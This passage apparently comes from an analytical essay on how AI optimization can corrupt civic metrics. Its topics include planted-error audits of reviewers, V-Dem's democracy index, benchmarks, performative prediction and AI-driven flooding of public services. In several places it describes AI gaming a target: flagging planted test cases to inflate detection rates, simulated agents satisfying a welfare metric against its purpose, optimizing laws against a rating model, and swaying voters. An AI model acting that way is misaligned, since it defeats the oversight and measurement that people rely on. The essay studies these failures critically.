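Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, and these users often expressed regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users therefore seem to have marked the AI down mainly for harm that they noticed.

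These results call for caution. Only some users rate conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The classifier was itself a version of Claude. It came within one severity level of human judgments more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, this is a lenient test.

Training toward high ratings also doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts and used a reward model to select among them. Stronger selection didn't change the share of disempowering answers much.

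A high satisfaction rating from reviewers could even be a warning that they are missing errors. In the annotation experiment, people who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its errors. Reviewers may like a system because it makes every file look simple, even the complicated ones.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

A more direct way to measure oversight is to insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the imaginary city's AI system produces 10,000 decisions, and an auditor secretly plants errors in 100 of them. Reviewers sign all 10,000 decisions but correct only 12 of the planted errors, so the sign-off rate is 100% and the detection rate is 12%. The auditor has to retrieve the other 88 before they take effect, or someone could lose their home because of the test.

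With only 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. That range shows that the reviewers miss most errors, but it is too wide to show whether a rise to 15% the following year is a real improvement.

The test can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors get through. Suppose the reviewers changed 88 other decisions, which brings the override rate to 1%. The auditor checks these and finds that 40 were real errors and 48 had been correct. If reviewers also catch 12% of real errors, there were about 40 / 0.12, or 330, and about 290 got through. If the detection rate is between 7% and 20%, the total number of real errors could be from 200 to 570. These estimates depend on real errors being as easy to notice as planted ones.

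Catching an error should count as oversight only if the decision changes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Reviewers who notice an error but can't get the system to accept their correction have completed only part of the loop.

Once the detection rate becomes a target, the office can raise it by choosing easier errors. If reviewers catch 60% of clerical slips, such as a wrong date, but none of the errors visible only in the full file, choosing a larger share of clerical slips will raise the rate.

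| Test | Clerical slips planted | Errors visible only in the full file | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 80 | 12 | 12% |
| Easier | 80 | 20 | 48 | 48% |

The detection rate quadruples although no reviewer has changed. Reviewers could raise it further by rejecting more decisions without reading them. If they sent back half of all decisions at random, they would catch about 50 of the planted errors but also reject about 4,950 ordinary decisions. The city therefore also needs to report how many sound decisions reviewers reject.

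Managers could also tell staff when a test was coming, much as some English hospitals brought in extra staff while inspectors measured waiting times. Planted cases may share a recognizable feature, such as an unusual file number, and an AI system told to raise the detection rate could learn to highlight those cases for reviewers. The detection rate for planted cases would then approach 100% while reviewers missed as many real errors as before. Some of this would be harder if the auditor reported to someone outside the office.

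The auditor can look for gaming by rechecking a random sample of ordinary decisions that reviewers have already signed. With about 290 real errors getting through, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 30. If reviewers caught 90% of real errors, it should contain about three. If the detection rate on the test rises from 12% to 90% and the auditor still finds about 30 errors, the reviewers have probably improved at the test without catching more real errors.

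## Whether democratic health can be measured well enough to optimize

Nobody can test a measure of democracy by planting errors, as an auditor can with a housing office's files, because no country has a correct score to compare against. One of the most detailed attempts to measure democracy is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that publishes yearly data for 182 countries. An AI system told to improve a country's democracy would need an objective something like V-Dem's scores, so it matters how V-Dem produces them.

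### How V-Dem produces a score

V-Dem can look up some facts, such as the share of adults who have the right to vote. Other questions need judgment, such as how far a government censors the media, and for these V-Dem asks experts, most of them academics. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country, at least three of whom should be nationals or permanent residents. It keeps their names secret, partly because repressive governments might harm them and partly because some countries have a reason to influence their own ratings.

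V-Dem's experts answer each question on a short scale. For example, they rate violence between civilians during an election from 0 (widespread violence) to 4 (none). Experts may apply the scale differently, so V-Dem also asks them to rate short descriptions of invented cases, and some experts rate more than one real country. Suppose an expert on Peru gives an invented case a 2 and an expert on Ghana gives the same case a 3. V-Dem's statistical model, which adapts methods from educational testing, estimates that the second expert is more lenient. If they then give Peru a 2 and Ghana a 3, the model can treat the two countries as roughly equal. It also gives less weight to experts who seem unreliable and reports a wider margin of error when experts disagree.

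V-Dem then combines related answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. For example, answers about vote buying, intimidation and the election authority contribute to an index of clean elections. A value of 0.5 marks the middle of the model's scale and doesn't mean half the votes were honest.

### A trade between clean elections and free expression

V-Dem's best-known result is its Electoral Democracy Index, which has five parts: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (X). The formula is

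½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4) + ½ × (O × S × C × A × X).

The first half of V-Dem's index is a weighted average, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Elected officials and suffrage count for less because a country can score well on both through formal rules alone. The second half multiplies the parts, so a zero in any of them makes the product zero. Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both approaches. Multiplying reflects the fact that universal suffrage hardly matters if elections are fraudulent. But people without a vote were still better off in Switzerland before 1971, where they could organize and protest, than in Mussolini's Italy, and averaging captures that difference. V-Dem's researchers had no strong reason to prefer either approach, so they gave the two halves equal weight.

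Suppose a country scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.5 for everything else, and an AI system finds a policy that makes elections cleaner but restricts the press.

| Situation | Clean elections | Expression | Weighted average | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Moderate restriction | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.395 |
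| Stronger restriction | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.6375 | 0.1225 | 0.38 |

The moderate restriction raises the index from 0.375 to 0.395, so a system that maximized the index would accept it. It would also accept the stronger restriction, even though the product falls. With clean elections at 0.7, expression could drop to about 0.33 before the index fell back to 0.375.

Some citizens might accept the moderate restriction, especially if officials had stolen the last three elections. Others would point out that citizens and experts both need a free press to find out whether officials have stolen an election. If censorship hides fraud from the experts, their rating for clean elections may rise partly because the press has become less free, and the extra 0.2 may not reflect cleaner elections.

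V-Dem's researchers, not the country's citizens, chose this rate of exchange. They set it to summarize countries, which is reasonable for researchers to do, and published their reasons. Coppedge and colleagues say their scheme is meant to "provide guidance, not to legislate in an authoritative fashion". If an AI system maximized the index, the researchers' weights would determine policy.

V-Dem has tested purely additive, purely multiplicative and differently weighted versions of the index, and they correlate with the official one at between 0.94 and 0.99. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference for comparing countries. But the correlations are high because most of the parts rise and fall together in real countries. An optimizer would search for policies that raise whichever part is easiest to raise, whether or not the others rise with it. For example, a country with perfect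 scores on four parts and no freedom of expression at all would score 0.375, the same as the country at the starting point. Such a country has probably never existed, so the correlations can't show how well the index would describe it.

### The dispute over global decline

Political scientists also disagree about whether measures like V-Dem's are accurate enough to show the direction of change. According to SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), V-Dem's latest annual report puts global democracy back at its late-1970s level and estimates that nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived under autocratic rule at the end of 2025.

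*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) questions earlier findings of global backsliding, meaning a decline in democracy that a state brings about itself. Most of the evidence for a global trend comes from expert ratings, so Little and Meng looked for signs of it in facts that need little judgment. If leaders around the world were undermining democracy, governing parties should lose elections less often, but they have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Winning parties' share of seats has fallen slightly. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limit made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press is mixed. More journalists have gone to prison since about 2000, but fewer have been murdered since about 2008.

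Little and Meng combined 12 such facts into an index, which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been. When they weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but most of this fall disappeared when they left out India and China. The reported share of the world's people who live in autocracies can depend a lot on how researchers classify a few very large countries.

Experts who rate democracies may have become stricter. There is much more news coverage of backsliding now, so an expert may hear about abuses that would have gone unreported in 1995, or may judge the same abuse more harshly. V-Dem's model can detect one strict expert among five, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. If all five became stricter together, the country's score would fall even if nothing in the country had changed.

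Ten V-Dem scholars, including several who run the project, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They accept that the model probably couldn't correct for a shift shared by all of a country's experts, but they doubt that a large one has happened. General pessimism should have lowered scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. A common mood should also have made countries' yearly changes more alike, but if anything they have become less alike over the past century.

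Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had revised their old ratings, which V-Dem allows. A pessimistic expert might decide that earlier scores had been too generous. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed a score since 2019, and those who did were not consistently more negative. This is weaker evidence than the uneven pattern across countries, because an expert could easily judge 2022 more harshly without revising their 2012 rating.

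The two sides disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. Knutsen and colleagues found that V-Dem's ratings for elections were the least likely to fall, while those for censorship, free expression and the treatment of civil society often fell. Little and Meng mostly measured elections and found them stable. Elections could well have held steady while these other freedoms declined.

Little and Meng argue that leaders restrict the press to win elections, so successful restrictions should show up in election results. That is plausible, but leaders may also cheat more because they have become less popular. Suppose voters in fair elections used to remove 30% of governments and would now remove 40%. If manipulation kept a quarter of the governments that would have lost in office, the observed rate would still be 30%. Little and Meng mention this possibility and know of no evidence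 for it. Their data end around 2020 or 2021, so they can't be used to check what V-Dem has reported for the years since.

### What factual indicators and expert ratings miss

Even factual indicators depend partly on the judgment of the people who code them. In one database that Little and Meng used, two people who coded the same election agreed between 58% and 98% of the time, depending on the question. In Little and Meng's own index, 43% of the yearly country records are missing at least a quarter of the 12 facts. Several of the facts are also easy to satisfy, so a country can get the highest score for competition between parties even if its government controls most of the television stations.

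The same fact can mean different things in different countries. According to Knutsen and colleagues, Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador to stay in office, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralized power. An index that counts term limits as a sign of democracy would have given Turkey a higher score for adopting them.

Leaders can also learn which facts observers count. One test for election fraud uses the second digits of vote totals from polling districts, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Knutsen and colleagues point out that once researchers had published the method, officials could randomize the digits. A leader who knows that foreign observers look for stuffed ballot boxes may pressure newspaper owners instead. Factual indicators could then become less accurate over time even if no government had ever made them an official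 target.

Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to the available measures, adds a third kind, which records individual events such as the closure of a newspaper or a court ruling against the government. Event records show in detail how a decline happens, but researchers find it hard to add the events up and compare countries because it is not obvious how to weigh different events, such as a newspaper closure and the dismissal of a judge, against each other.

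In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues map observable facts onto expert scores. In principle, researchers could use older ratings to learn which facts usually go with which scores, then check whether recent ratings are harsher than the facts would suggest. But a gap would not show whether the experts have become stricter or leaders have found methods that the facts don't capture.

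*Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, distinguishes the objectivity of the person measuring, the method, and the thing measured. Little and Meng's indicators do well on the first two. But researchers who agree on how often governments lose elections can still disagree about whether that is what democracy means.

### Language models as raters

Language models could rate countries much more cheaply than thousands of experts. They could also help with the problem of changing standards, because a researcher could use the same version of a model to rate documents from 1995 and 2025.

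However, a model trained on news has been trained on years of articles about democratic decline, so it might share the experts' bias. Researchers could test for this by removing names and dates from the documents and checking whether the ratings change.

Running the model five times would not replace five experts, because the runs would tend to make the same mistakes. If five raters make independent errors of typical size 1, the error in their average is about 0.45. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's error rises to about 0.92, hardly better than a single rater's. The runs would also agree with each other, and V-Dem's approach treats agreement among raters as a reason for confidence.

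Language models would be easier to optimize against than human experts. A government can't ask V-Dem's anonymous experts how they would rate a draft censorship law. If a language model did the rating and the government had access to it, an AI system could test thousands of versions of the law and choose the one with the best score. The AI system could do the same with the official reports that the rating model reads.

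### Two proposals for a welfare objective

Supporters of optimization can reply that governments and companies already optimize, usually for growth or profit. If democracy and well-being aren't measured, an AI system that maximizes growth will give them no weight and may reduce them to their minimum. Even a flawed measure might be better than none. Two proposals from 2026 are based on this view, though both measure people's welfare more than their political power.

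*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) argues that a regulator can't tell whether someone has broken a qualitative rule, such as the European Union's requirement for human oversight, without a metric. This is too strong, since courts regularly decide whether someone was negligent without using a numerical score. But a number would make violations easier to detect, and Kandasamy wants governments to monitor one continuously. Kandasamy's proposed metric, also called the Human Utility Factor, multiplies agency, well-being and economic stability, so a high value for one can't fully compensate for a very low value for another. Governments would influence it by changing the extent of automation, the amount of redistribution and the share of people in work.

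Kandasamy tested the metric in a simulated economy. Agents that followed the mathematical solution came within 0.2 hours a week of the best level of automation. Agents that learned only from the reward found a different solution, with a lot of automation and little redistribution. It satisfied the metric but violated its purpose, a Goodhart failure in the proposal's own simulation that Kandasamy reports openly. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. That would block this solution, but not others that nobody has noticed yet.

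A simpler index in the same paper shows how a formula can contain a value judgment. It multiplies inflation-adjusted income per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and then divides by consumer prices, so prices count twice. If real income and inequality stayed the same while prices rose by 20%, the index would fall by about 17%. Kandasamy defends this choice by arguing that the two price adjustments cover different goods. But a government that maximized this index would treat a 1% rise in prices as about as bad as a 1% fall in real income, which many economists and voters would reject.

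*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) makes the other proposal. It defines flourishing as a condition in which people's lives, relationships, communities and surroundings are good, and would measure it across six areas: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Its metric, Return on Flourishing, is how much a policy or AI system improves flourishing compared with what would have happened without it, relative to its costs and risks. A company could use it to check whether an AI tool that saves money also makes its staff lonelier.

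Ruan and colleagues call flourishing a "governing objective function" for AI systems, but say that Return on Flourishing is not a ready-made reward function. They want the public to help specify it and want safeguards to stop gains in one area from hiding serious losses in another. In V-Dem's index, such a safeguard could prevent better elections from masking a decline in press freedom, or the reverse. Their framework has not been tested in the field, and its weights have no empirical basis yet.

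Societal health metrics would rely partly on what people say about their own lives, and setting official targets for those answers invites manipulation, as it does with surveys of trust. A government could try to meet a happiness target by improving people's lives, but it could also change the survey questions, run the survey in summer, or have an AI system send people cheerful messages the week before.

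### Using votes instead of a formula

An AI system could also learn from votes, so nobody would have to write a formula. In the imaginary city, it might propose several ways to divide the money for street repairs, let residents vote, and use the results to design better proposals. Residents would decide how to weigh a busy road against a quiet one.

Putting small, well-defined questions to a majority vote seems a good idea, but winning a majority is also only a metric. Among 1,000 residents, a rule that gave 510 people €10 each and took €50 each from the other 490 could win the vote, although the losses would be almost five times the gains. Constitutions protect minorities partly for this reason, and an AI system optimizing for majority support would need similar limits.

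A system that gains from winning votes could also try to change voters' views instead of the proposals. Conversations with an AI model have already led many people to sign real petitions. Using votes to measure democratic health is circular, because a vote is good evidence of what people want only if they can speak freely, get accurate information and vote without fear. If the system weakened those conditions, its approval could rise.

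### Who decides what democracy means

Some objections would remain even if the measurements were perfect. Many people value democracy partly as a procedure. Suppose an AI system could predict the result of every local vote exactly, and the city cancelled the votes and carried out the predicted decisions. Residents would get the same bus routes and taxes, but they would lose the ability to change the result by arguing with their neighbours, or to remove the people in charge.

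*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arrangement loses legitimacy when it bypasses public participation, and that people then resist it or withdraw. The city's residents might therefore protest a decision that came from a prediction, even if they would have accepted the same decision after a vote.

A supporter of optimization could answer that a good index would include democratic procedure. V-Dem's index measures suffrage, elected officials and clean elections, so a system that maximized it would have no reason to cancel national elections. The objection is therefore weaker against V-Dem's index than against welfare metrics. But the system would still be redesigning the institutions through which citizens are supposed to control the government, and citizens would need some way to reject its changes even when the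 index went up.

Citizens also disagree about what democracy is. Coppedge and colleagues identify seven principles in the research on democracy. Under the majoritarian principle, the majority should be able to get its way, and under the consensual principle, it shouldn't disregard minorities. V-Dem found both impossible to measure fully and defensibly, so it publishes separate indices for the other five. An objective that combined all seven would have to weigh majority rule against minority protection, although political parties campaign on that kind of question.

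Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science can tell people what goal to optimize a society for, and that a single number is a gross oversimplification. They worry that things that are hard to count, such as friendship, solidarity and freedom, could get lost. Elected governments, however, already have to choose between competing goals without such a science. They can do so legitimately because voters can replace them and reverse their choices. A fixed objective would need some equivalent check.

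### Describing, warning and maximizing

How good a measure needs to be depends on what people use it for. A measure used to describe democracy has to distinguish countries that clearly differ and include an estimate of its uncertainty. V-Dem does both well. Its index correlates at 0.85 and 0.90 with two other well-known ratings, although those also rely on human judgment and could share some of its errors. The dispute with Little and Meng matters most for small changes in the global average, and neither side doubts that Hungary has become less democratic.

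A warning requires more, because the measure has to detect a decline in one country soon enough for people to respond. V-Dem publishes its data each March for the previous year, so a crackdown in January would first appear in the figures 14 months later. False alarms are also likely. Suppose 10 of 182 countries begin to decline in a given year, and a measure flags eight of them along with 10% of the 172 that do not. It would flag about 25 countries, and only about a third of the warnings would be right. Warnings with that error rate would be a poor basis for sanctions, but they would still justify sending someone to investigate.

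When measures are used as warnings, disagreement between them can also be useful. If experts report more censorship while election results look normal, an investigator knows to start with the press. Ruan and colleagues suggest that declines in flourishing could serve as early warnings, which seems more realistic than using their metrics as a reward function.

A measure has to meet much stricter conditions if a system is going to maximize it. It has to stay accurate in situations no country has been in before, even while a capable system searches for its errors. Citizens would have to accept its weights as policy, and it has to respond to real improvements quickly enough for the system to learn from them. V-Dem's index doesn't meet these conditions. Most countries' scores showed no significant change over ten years, so a system that adjusted its policies every month would mostly be reacting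 to noise. Neither welfare proposal has been shown to meet them.

Narrower targets can be safer when the metric is close to what people want. A city could reasonably ask an AI system to shorten the queues at its polling stations, because voters want to wait less. The city would still have to check that the queues hadn't become shorter because fewer people came to vote.

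## Why AI optimization may move faster than metric revision

Once someone noticed the one-tap forms, the imaginary city could rewrite its participation score at the next council meeting. The definitions of national and international metrics change much more slowly. How misleading a metric becomes before it is revised depends on how quickly optimization weakens it and on the *revision interval*, the time between changes to its definition.

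### How often institutions revise their metrics

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for calculating gross domestic product and related totals. Singh (2025) lists versions from 1953, 1968, 1993 and 2008. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) introduced the next one, partly to account for globalization and digitalization. Versions have therefore been 15 to 25 years apart. Planning for the latest revision began after a request in 2020, and the UN Statistics Division hopes that countries will switch to the new version in 2029 or 2030. Until then, some countries will be using definitions more than 20 years old.

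Censuses also change slowly. The United Nations prepared its current world census programme ten years after launching the previous one, and in that decade many countries switched to digital methods or began counting people from existing registers.

Surveys and expert ratings appear more often. The OECD surveyed trust in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and V-Dem publishes new democracy scores every year. But publishing new results doesn't mean redefining the metric. The OECD can say that trust hardly changed between 2023 and 2025 only because it asked a comparable question both times.

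The same need for comparison slows most revisions. If the city stopped counting one-tap comments, its score would fall, much as China's air seemed to get worse when monitoring became more honest. To avoid a misleading drop, the city could recalculate earlier years, but only if it had kept the original records. International standards also have to stay comparable across countries, so the UN Statistics Division suggests common dates for the new SNA as guidelines.

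Some definitions also have legal force. Changes to the SNA pass into the European Union's standard, and ISI (2025), the international association of statisticians, notes that the resulting figures greatly affect member states' budgets. A government that stands to lose money will want time to examine and contest a new definition.

Slow revision can also help protect a metric from political pressure. World Bank staff could move China back to 78th place within weeks because they had few written rules to follow. A statistical office able to change a definition that quickly might repair a damaged metric sooner, but its government could also ask for a more flattering definition.

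### Benchmarks under pressure

AI benchmarks are probably the best-documented example of metrics under constant optimization. A benchmark is a set of test problems on which developers compete for high scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes a fixed benchmark as a sample from one distribution of problems. A high score shows that a model makes few errors on that distribution, but not how it will do when the problems change. If the problems have leaked into the training data, the score may not show even that, because the model may already have seen the answers.

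Developers can test a model, adjust it and test it again on the same day, so they can complete many rounds of optimization before anyone writes a replacement benchmark.

A rapidly rising score may reflect real improvement in the model rather than a Goodhart failure. Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 90% on a benchmark's public problems, but from 40% to only 70% on new problems of the same type and difficulty. About 30 points of the rise reflect better ability on such problems, and the other 20 probably come from leaked answers or from tuning the model to the test. Even without any gaming, a benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once they all score close to 100%.

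Even the 30 points might not carry over to work outside the test. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an isolated AI system that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not generalize beyond the laboratory. This prediction is about a system nobody has built, but it fits Christiano's point that machine learning helps most with goals that give quick feedback.

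Benchmarks are a poor guide to how quickly a civic metric would fail, because optimization needs quick feedback. A developer gets a benchmark score within hours, but a city may have to wait four years for its next election to measure turnout. However, civic metrics are harder to check and replace. A benchmark's creators usually know the correct answers, so they can write new problems to test how much of a gain is real. They can also withdraw the benchmark with a public announcement, because no national budget depends on it.

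### A simple model of decay

The effect of the two speeds can be calculated with a simple model. Suppose an indicator's validity, meaning how well it tracks its construct, starts at 1 after each revision and then decays at rate k. After t years, exp(−kt) is left. If a revision restores it to 1 every T years, its average validity is

(1 − exp(−kT)) / (kT).

The decay rate k is easier to picture as a half-life, the time validity takes to fall by half, which is about 0.69/k. The table shows average validity for some invented half-lives.

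| Half-life of validity | Revision every 5 years | Revision every year | Revision every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 3 months | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

If an indicator is revised every five years, cutting its half-life from ten years to three months lowers its average validity from 0.85 to 0.07, and it is almost useless after the first year. Average validity depends only on the ratio of the revision interval to the half-life, so to get back to 0.85, an institution would have to revise the indicator about every six weeks, or 40 times as often.

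Nobody has measured such a half-life for turnout or trust, but some evidence suggests that AI can make a signal less informative. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's list of examples, *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, describes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing website. Employers used to learn something about applicants from a tailored letter because it took effort to write. As applicants began using AI, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%. Employers relied more on work history instead, which suggests that people can sometimes replace a damaged signal without waiting for a formal revision.

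The model may overstate the loss of validity because it assumes that validity keeps falling towards zero. Some voter turnout, for example, comes from people who would vote whatever messages they received. If optimization could not affect half of an indicator's validity, average validity in the worst case would be about 0.54 instead of 0.07.

A revision may not fully restore validity, because an AI system that has learned to raise one version of a score can probably reuse some of what it learned on the next. Revisions also take time to design. If a metric's validity halves every three months and a new definition takes a year to prepare, only a sixteenth of the original validity will be left when the new definition arrives, and its designers will have based it on year-old behaviour.

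### When predictions change what they predict

The decay model treats the construct as fixed while the indicator drifts away from it. But publishing a number about people, or acting on it, can change what they do. *Performative prediction* is the formal study of predictions that influence their own outcomes. According to the 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020, though economists had worked on the underlying problem since the 1950s.

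In ordinary machine learning, the designer looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the source depends on the model in use. The designer has to judge a model θ by its errors on D(θ), the data that people produce after its release, so every change to the model also changes the data used to judge it.

Suppose the city publishes a forecast of the percentage of residents who will comment on a plan, and residents are more likely to comment when they expect others to. If the forecast is p, the actual percentage is 20 + 0.5p. A forecast of 20% leads to 30% commenting. The city then forecasts 30% and gets 35%, forecasts 35% and gets 37.5%, and approaches 40%. A forecast of 40% produces 40%, so the city has no reason to revise it. Researchers call a model whose forecast holds steady in this way *performatively stable*.

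Revising the forecast works here because each extra point in the forecast changes participation by only half a point. If residents reacted more strongly, so that participation were 1.5p − 20, a forecast of 40 would still be correct. But a forecast of 41 would lead to participation of 41.5, and a revised forecast of 41.5 would lead to 42.25. Each revision would move the city further from 40. Revising more often can therefore amplify the reaction it is meant to correct.

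Stability and accuracy also don't guarantee a good result. Suppose 60% of a district's residents will comment if the city holds meetings there, and 20% will if it doesn't. An AI system sends staff to hold meetings only in districts where it predicts at least half of residents will comment. If it predicts 60%, the city holds meetings and 60% comment; if it predicts 20%, the city holds none and 20% comment. Both predictions are perfectly accurate, so a city that judged the system by its accuracy would have no reason to prefer the 60% prediction.

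Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however much the predictions influence them, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) notes that most research in the field has focused on finding stable models. For a measure of self-government, which stable outcome a society reaches matters at least as much as stability itself.

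### Letters, complaints and vendor responses

AI can also weaken an indicator that nobody has made a target. Public bodies can use the number of complaints they receive to see where services are failing. A complaint, like a petition signature, is better evidence of strong feeling when it takes some effort, and complaining is getting easier. Computer Weekly reports that a person can use AI to appeal against a council tax band with one click, for about 12p.

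In FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, says that a request to vendors used to bring in perhaps 10 responses and now brings in 500, because everyone gives it to a chatbot. This was a conference remark, not a count, but other agencies have noticed the problem too. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked vendors how it could distinguish companies with real experience from those that had only generated a good proposal.

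British public bodies described similar problems to The Guardian in November 2026. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of local government lawyers, said complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and most are now about ten times that, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. A caseworker for a Labour MP thought AI had helped write about half the emails her office received.

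Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same interviews, so they don't confirm each other. Some details also changed. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that Evans described complaints as "very long, repetitive". The phrase appears in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, in a summary of what officials had said about requests for information.

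Official counts have risen less than these descriptions suggest. Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* reports that UK central government bodies received a record 94,526 freedom of information requests in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. Transport for London also had a record year, just 5% above its previous peak. Greater length may explain more of the strain than greater numbers. If a council received 14% more complaints and each was ten times as long, its staff would have over 11 times as many pages to read, but the annual number of complaints would show hardly any of that increase.

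AI's part in court backlogs is even harder to estimate. Mint's *How AI is breaking the British state* says that the backlog in employment tribunals rose by 55% in a year, largely because of claims made with AI. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), an AI-assisted newsdesk summary of a Guardian report, gives 70,000 open cases at the end of June and 14,000 new single-claimant claims from April to June, 28% more than a year earlier. If these figures cover the same kinds of cases, the backlog grew by about 25,000, while new claims increased by about 3,000 a quarter, or 12,000 a year. Even if AI caused every extra claim, more than half of the growth would need another explanation. The tribunals also closed fewer cases, perhaps partly because AI-written claims take longer to read.

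### The research on agentic flooding

Kommersant's *The Guardian*, a Russian summary of the report, links it to researchers who had already named the problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines *agentic flooding* as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a public service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

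Researchers used AI models to search 12 countries for services where AI had changed demand, and a human reviewer checked the results. A case was included only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outsider attributed the change to AI. Of the 2,288 services the search suggested, 84 met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these.

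Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In 87%, chatbots wrote text that people then submitted themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, and some of the letters they received were over 4,000 pages long.

The dataset includes only surges that someone had already blamed on AI, so it can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT came out. The high share of chatbot text may also reflect what officials can recognize, since a short form filled in by an AI agent looks the same as one filled in by a person. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate.

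Making it easier to complain could make some comparisons more accurate. Suppose the city fails to collect the rubbish from 100 homes in each of two districts. In one, 30 households complain, and in the other only 10 do, because fewer residents are comfortable writing to officials. If AI raises the number of complaining households to 60 in each district, the figures will correctly show that both have the same problem. But total complaints will have risen from 40 to 120 without any change in the service, so comparisons with earlier years will be misleading. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) notes that AI can also affect the quality of requests, making some clearer and more complete but producing others that are wordy and cite laws that don't exist.

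### Goodhart's Collapse

Officials have trouble keeping up because AI makes a complaint much cheaper to write without making it equally cheap to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this difference. For any task, the cost of automating it is

H / (K × (A + P)),

where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. The cost of verifying the result is

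w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. Doubling the available computing power halves the first cost but leaves the second unchanged.

Some civic goals are very expensive to verify because their outcomes take a long time to learn. The city can find out within a day whether a resident submitted a form, but it might take four years to find out whether residents have more say. If the same expert were paid the same wage throughout each wait, verifying the second would cost about 1,460 times as much.

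A company or government may give an AI system a task that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The system can then raise its metric without anyone checking the outcome it stands for. Catalini and colleagues call the result "Goodhart's Collapse". They expect the range of such tasks to grow, partly because AI takes over the junior work that trains experts, leaving fewer people who can check its work.

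The argument is a clear explanation of why optimization could outpace checking, but its formulas are assumptions rather than measured relationships. The effort needed to verify a decision does not always grow in proportion to the delay before its consequences appear, because an auditor can often spot a bad decision long before then by reading the file.

The model's main measure of the problem can also mislead. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero, even though nobody can afford to check anything the AI does. Their model also includes the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check. That share is a better guide because it would correctly be zero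 in this example.

### What could slow optimization or speed up revision

Catalini and colleagues think institutions can prevent the collapse. They suggest tools that make an AI system's behaviour easier for experts to inspect, simulated practice to train new experts, and systems that become more cautious when oversight weakens. They are less hopeful about using AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors.

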